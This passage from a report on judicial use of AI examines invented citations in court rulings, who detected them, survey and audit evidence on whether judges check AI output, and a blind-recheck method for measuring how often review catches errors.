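In South Africa, Opperman saw a prima facie case of professional misconduct and planned to send the judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers. South African law has no formal way to remove acting judges, and the body that disciplines judges may in practice lose its power over them when their term ends. But acting judges remain enrolled as lawyers, so the council can still investigate them after that. Opperman considers invented authorities more serious from a judge than from a lawyer, because a lawyer's opponent would normally expose them.

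In the US, a litigant who believes a judge left a decision to AI will find it very hard to sue the judge. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a man in a Nevada divorce case claimed Judge Mari Parlade had relied "wholly" on AI to deny his motions. He argued that judicial immunity did not protect Parlade because a decision made without any human thought is not a judicial act. A federal district court dismissed the suit on 12 August 2026.

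*Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made* (Berman, 2026) quotes the court's reasoning that immunity covers even mistaken or malicious acts, unless the act is not judicial in nature or the judge clearly lacks all jurisdiction. The court reasoned that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function and that the dispute concerned a case before Parlade. It also noted that the plaintiff cited no authority showing that relying on AI removes a judge's jurisdiction.

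The court held only that an allegation of AI use does not remove immunity from a lawsuit. It did not decide whether Parlade had used AI, or whether a judge may delegate a decision to it. The case was also a poor test of these questions. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, Parlade had rejected five motions for lacking a required heading, which the plaintiff had included but not in capital letters. The plaintiff took the rejection as proof that only a machine had read the motions, though a hurried person could also have missed the heading. In its *Order to Show Cause* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada counted at least ten federal suits by the same plaintiff over state court matters, none of them successful.

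Immunity leaves litigants free to appeal, but an appeal court may be just as unable to find out how the judge reached the decision.

### Who noticed

| Ruling | Who used AI | Who found the problem | Time until someone raised it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | A law clerk | The defendants | Three days at most | Judge replaced the order |
| New Jersey | An intern | The defendants | 22 days | Judge withdrew the opinion, then reached the same result |
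| Chubut | Apparently the judge | The appeal judges | About four months | Appeal court annulled the conviction; higher court reversed the annulment |
| Johannesburg | Not established | The father's lawyers | Less than seven weeks | Appeal court upheld the order; one judge referred the acting judge to a regulator |
| Quebec fraud case | Not established | Apparently the defendants | Unknown | Appeal pending when National reported |
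| Cali | Not established | The defence | Before the trial ended | Supreme Court protected the defendant's rights |

In five of the six cases, a party with a reason to attack the ruling seems to have exposed the problem. In the sixth, Chubut, the appeal judges noticed a sentence that the trial judge had signed and neither side had raised. There is no sign in any of the cases that the judge or staff caught the error first, partly because an error that a clerk corrects before publication never becomes a case.

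Several of the parties who found errors had good legal help. They included a state government, a company with a large law firm and a wealthy father with senior barristers. A person without a lawyer would be much less likely to look up every citation. In debt collection cases like those in Los Angeles, where most defendants never respond, the losing side may not even read the ruling.

Most of the errors were also easy to prove once someone checked. The defendants in New Jersey, for instance, knew what they had and had not said. Nobody uncovered any of these cases by noticing that a draft had left out an important argument.

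AI use that produces no obvious error is even harder to detect. In February 2026, a federal appeals court reviewed a ruling on Texas election law by a judge who had told a newspaper about using AI on a Texas election case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) reports that the appeals court could not tell whether it was the same case. Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge* describes a similar problem in Johannesburg, where even twelve undisputed errors did not prove that the judge had used AI, and judges' deliberations are confidential.

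Colombia's Constitutional Court had an easier task in T-323 than the appeal judges in Esquel, because the Cartagena judge had included ChatGPT's answers in the ruling under review. Giammalva Bonfigli compares the Constitutional Court's decision with the Esquel annulment in *Copiar y pegar*. If the Esquel judge had disclosed using AI, the appeal judges would not have had to infer it from a stray sentence, and a saved copy of the prompts would have shown what the judge had asked for. Such a record could remain confidential unless an appeal court needed it.

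### What published cases cannot show

These cases prove that AI errors can reach rulings, but they cannot show how often reviewers miss them. The number of cases that become public depends on four things:

public cases = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*) × *d*

Here *N* is the number of AI-assisted rulings, *e* is the share of drafts with a serious error, *c* is the share of those errors that the court catches, and *d* is the chance that someone outside the court notices an error the court missed and makes it public.

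Two hypothetical court systems each issue 10,000 AI-assisted rulings, and 10 percent of the drafts contain errors. In the first, reviewers correct 98 percent of the 1,000 faulty drafts, and the errors in half of the remaining 20 become public. In the second, reviewers correct only 20 percent, and the errors in 1.25 percent of the remaining 800 become public. Both systems have ten public cases, but the first has ten undiscovered faulty rulings and the second has 790.

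None of the four quantities is known for any of the courts above. Surveys give some idea of how many judges use AI, but not of how many rulings it assisted. In one, 60 percent of 112 US judges reported using at least one AI tool, according to Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026). According to National, counts of fictitious citations include only those that judges and other adjudicators catch and write about. The counts could therefore rise simply because more lawyers have learned to check.

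Public cases can also make AI's role seem larger than it is. Judges and clerks mixed up references long before chatbots existed, and some of the errors in Johannesburg, such as a wrong page number for a real case, could be ordinary carelessness. An invented case name is stronger evidence of AI, but it remains unclear who or what produced the invented names in Quebec and Johannesburg.

Courts could fairly easily estimate how many invented precedents have gone unnoticed. They could draw a random sample of published rulings, look up every citation and count the cases that do not exist. This would not reveal omissions or show which errors came from AI, but it would include rulings that nobody had a reason to challenge.

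## Surveys and audits of whether supervision takes place

A court can find out whether judges check AI output by surveying them or by auditing their work. Surveys take less effort, so they are easier to find than audits. Surveys show fairly well how many judges use AI and under what rules, but they are poor evidence of how well anyone checks the output.

### US federal judges

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports on a December 2025 survey of a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal judges identified for the study. Of the 502 judges, 112 (22.3 percent) replied. More than 60 percent of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4 percent did so daily or weekly. The most common use was legal research, at 30 percent. Only two judges reported using AI to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed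 in cases.

The researchers' margin of error of about 9 percentage points accounts only for random sampling error, not for the 390 judges who never answered. The share of AI users in the full sample would be 14 percent if none of those judges used AI and 91 percent if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but judges who dislike AI, or who would rather not admit to using it, may well have ignored the email.

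Fewer than three in ten judges had attended a training course. About 45 percent said that court administrators had not offered them any training, and another 16 percent were unsure. Most of those who remembered an offer had taken it up.

A third of the judges allowed their staff to use AI, 20 percent formally prohibited it, 18 percent discouraged it and 24 percent had no official policy. These categories don't reliably show what judges allow in practice. One judge who chose "formally prohibited" lets clerks use AI for research on Westlaw, while another who chose "permitted and encouraged" forbids it for writing orders and opinions. Another judge used no AI tools but received research findings from a spouse who did, a situation few chambers policies would cover.

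The questionnaire had no question about how judges check AI output, but some described their approach in optional comments. One requires independent verification of everything AI produces. Another would dismiss a clerk for citing an invented case. In a third judge's chambers, a clerk finished a legal memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases it cited were fake. Such errors are easiest to spot after doing the research oneself, but using AI at that point saves no time.

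Another judge worried about reviewing other people's work and missing a nuance that doing the work personally would have revealed. This comment is more useful than a promise to verify everything, because it describes how review fails.

### A rough baseline from 2023

According to UNESCO's *Draft Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2024), 44 percent of respondents to an earlier UNESCO survey had used AI tools for work, and only 9 percent said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training. *Use of AI tools in the Colombian Judiciary* (Gutiérrez and Peralta, 2025) reports that the survey had 563 respondents from 96 countries and that half of those who had used AI had done so only sporadically.

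UNESCO's 9 percent and the 39 percent of US federal judges who recalled an offer of training come from groups too different for the comparison to show that institutions have caught up. UNESCO's respondents included prosecutors, lawyers and researchers from its own network, many in countries with far fewer resources than the US federal courts.

### Does the judge know that AI was involved?

Judges can review an AI-assisted draft more carefully only if they know that AI assisted it, and in Brazil many apparently did not know. *O uso da Inteligência Artificial Generativa no Poder Judiciário Brasileiro* (Maranhão, 2024) reports a survey that the CNJ sent to every judge and staff member in May 2024. It received answers from 1,681 judges (9.1 percent) and 16,844 staff (6 percent). About half of each group had tried generative AI, but often only in private life, and 224 of the judges had used it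 professionally.

Eighty-three percent of the judges said their aides had never told them about using generative AI for work. This figure covers all judges, including those whose aides used no AI, so it cannot support Maranhão's claim that most aides hide their use. The staff's own answers suggest a smaller but still substantial problem. More than a third of those who had used generative AI at work chose an answer meaning either that they had not told their immediate superior or that the question did not apply.

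Of the 284 judges whose aides had told them about using AI, 63 percent had encouraged it and only 18 percent had started reviewing the work more carefully. Maranhão concludes that judges encourage AI without understanding the need for review. This may be right, but the answers add up to 100 percent, so judges could apparently pick only one. A judge who had done both would have had to leave one out.

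The US survey has a similar limitation. When Jaitley and colleagues asked judges how their staff used AI, several said they did not know. The New Jersey judge whose intern secretly used ChatGPT would presumably have sincerely answered that the chambers prohibited it.

### Nearly everyone reports checking

Two surveys in Colombia asked judges and court staff whether they verified chatbots' answers, one near the start of a 50-hour course on AI in early 2024 and the other at the end. Gutiérrez and Peralta found that only 4 percent of respondents in the first survey and 1 percent in the second said they used the answers "without any verification or correction". The rest said they verified or corrected the answers, or used them to understand an issue and then wrote their own text.

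There are several reasons to doubt these answers, which would imply that automation bias hardly exists in Colombian courts. The course taught the risks of AI, so by the end everybody knew which answer was respectable. The first questionnaire was completed by 1,391 people and the second by 824, and the researchers could not match each person's answers across the two. The people who dropped out may have been less careful.

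People can also mean different things by "verification". One person checks that a cited case exists, another reads the case, and a third repeats the search to see what the chatbot left out. All three can truthfully say they verified the answer, but only the third has much chance of noticing a missing precedent.

A deeper problem is that people cannot report errors they never noticed. A judge who misses half of the mistakes in AI drafts remembers checking each draft carefully until it looked right. Better memory or more honesty would not change the judge's survey answer.

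In Brazil, 49 percent of judges who had used generative AI said they did not trust its results, and 33 percent complained of errors or inaccuracies. Maranhão takes this as a sign that judges are resisting automation bias. The complaints show that judges notice at least some errors. But judges can distrust a tool without checking its output, and in Green and Chen's experiments people's impressions of a tool had little to do with how accurate it had been on their cases.

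Judges' answers can be unreliable even about whether they use AI. Fifteen of the US judges reported using particular AI tools for their work, three of them every week, but shortly afterwards said that they did not use AI in their work. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that the reason may be an oversight or infrequent use. Judges' answers about how carefully they check AI output are probably even less reliable.

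Better questions would help somewhat. Instead of asking about general habits, a survey could ask about the most recent AI output a judge relied on, and whether the judge opened each cited source and changed anything of substance. For embarrassing admissions, researchers sometimes use randomised response. Each judge privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" on heads whatever the truth, and answers honestly on tails. Nobody can tell what one judge's "yes" means, but the true share can still be calculated:

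true share = 2 × (share answering "yes") − 1

If 60 percent answer "yes" to having signed an AI-assisted draft without reading all of it, the true share is about 20 percent. The method needs a large sample, because the margin of error would be around 18 percentage points with 112 judges and around 5 with Brazil's 1,681. It also measures only what judges know about their own behaviour, so it could reveal checks they skipped but not errors they missed while checking.

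### What courts report about their controls

Institutions can answer surveys too, and some of their answers are easier to verify. In the CNJ's November 2025 survey of 51 Brazilian courts, 21 said they had a complete, auditable log of their AI systems' operations, 16 had a partial one and nine had none. Fourteen regularly produced statistics on how people used the tools, and 11 did not monitor use at all.

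The courts rated invented content and other errors as a very serious concern, but inadequate human supervision as only a moderate one. Perhaps they believe that their judges catch the errors, but few courts were in a position to know. Of the 157 court AI projects in CNJ's companion survey, only 32 regularly tracked any performance indicators, and only seven listed a test plan among their documents.

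The courts gave these answers themselves. An auditor who asked to see the 21 complete logs might find that some record who logged in and when, but not what the AI wrote.

### Audits

An audit of human oversight can check whether a procedure exists, whether people follow it, or whether it catches errors. The results can differ widely for the same system, and the last check takes the most resources.

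In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit, which has a legal right to see government records, examined nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies. Only three met all of its basic requirements. The other six had problems ranging from poor control over the algorithm's performance to bias and weak security. This was a much tougher test than a questionnaire, because the auditors could compare the agencies' claims with their documents and systems. The auditors tested the agencies' controls but did not measure how many wrong outputs officials caught.

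The external auditors of VioGén, the Spanish police tool for domestic violence cases, had no such powers, so they relied on published information and interviews, including with women whose risk the tool had assessed. Interviews can reveal problems that logs don't record, such as a frightened woman misunderstanding the questions, but they cannot establish which scores were wrong.

Worledge and colleagues' recheck of debt collection files in Los Angeles comes closest to measuring how often review in a working court catches errors, though the court was reviewing creditors' paperwork, not AI. The court had caught none of the six most serious defects in their random sample. With so few defects, the true catch rate could be as high as about 39 percent, but even that would be alarming for a review that everyone involved presumably believed was taking place.

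| Review | Access | What it examined | Catch rate measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNJ's surveys of courts and projects | Courts' own answers | Whether controls exist | No |
| Netherlands Court of Audit | Government records and systems | Whether controls exist and meet requirements | No |
| External audit of VioGén | Published information and interviews | How people experience and follow the tool | No |
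| Los Angeles recheck | Court case files | Whether review caught defects | Yes, but for review of creditors' files |

The Los Angeles method would also work for AI output. It requires the original material, the decision and someone qualified to re-examine them. Many courts would struggle to apply it because they never kept the AI's output.

### The records a court would need

A court would need to keep five things to measure its own oversight.

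The software has to save the draft or score as first shown, before anyone edits it, along with the version of the tool and the judge's instructions. Otherwise the record of the tool's errors disappears as soon as someone corrects them. Brazil's compulsory log of AI use does not have to include any of these records, whereas the platform in the JudgeGPT trial stored whole conversations.

The court should keep the final decision, because comparing it with the AI's first output shows what changed. It should also keep any provisional view the judge recorded before seeing the output.

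A judge who has a 12-page draft open for 40 seconds before signing has not read it on screen. A long time is much weaker evidence that the judge did read it, because the judge may have been doing something else while the draft was open. Judges who know they are being timed may also leave drafts open for appearance's sake, so time records are better for spotting impossible workloads than for assessing individual judges.

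A short menu with options such as style, fact, law and outcome would be enough to record the reasons for changes to a draft. The menu should be optional, in line with CEPEJ's guidelines, because a compulsory explanation would make accepting the draft the easier choice. Supervisors should not use the answers in performance reviews.

In a **blind recheck**, someone who has not seen the AI's output decides a sample of the same cases from the file. This takes more work than the other four records, but they cannot replace it. A rechecker who starts from the AI's draft is subject to the same automation bias as the judge and will tend to miss the same omissions.

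The sample has to include drafts that judges left alone. Suppose judges sign 10,000 AI-drafted rulings in a year, having changed the outcome in 600 and kept it in 9,400. The court rechecks 200 of the changed cases and 400 of the unchanged ones:

| | Changed by the judge | Kept by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rulings | 600 | 9,400 |
| Rechecked | 200 | 400 |
| Draft outcome was wrong | 120 (60%) | 12 (3%) |
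| Estimated wrong drafts in total | 360 | 282 |

The judges caught about 360 of 642 wrong drafts, a catch rate of 56 percent. They also changed about 240 of the 9,358 correct drafts, a false override rate of 2.6 percent. If the court had rechecked only the changed cases, it would not have found the 282 wrong drafts that the judges missed.

Twelve errors in 400 unchanged cases is consistent with a true error rate of about 1.6 to 5.2 percent, so the catch rate could be anywhere from roughly 43 to 71 percent. Sampling more unchanged cases would narrow this range more than sampling more changed ones.

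The recheckers will make mistakes too, and where errors in the drafts are rare, the recheckers' mistakes can outnumber them. If 3 percent of the unchanged drafts are wrong and the recheckers are wrong 5 percent of the time, they will disagree with nearly 8 percent of the drafts. A court that counted every disagreement as an error its judges missed would report more than twice as many missed errors as there were. A second rechecker should therefore review each disagreement. Some cases will have more than one defensible answer, and these should be counted separately.

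Small courts do not decide enough cases to run such an audit alone. Several courts that use the same drafting tool could pool their samples, provided they all save the tool's output in the same format.
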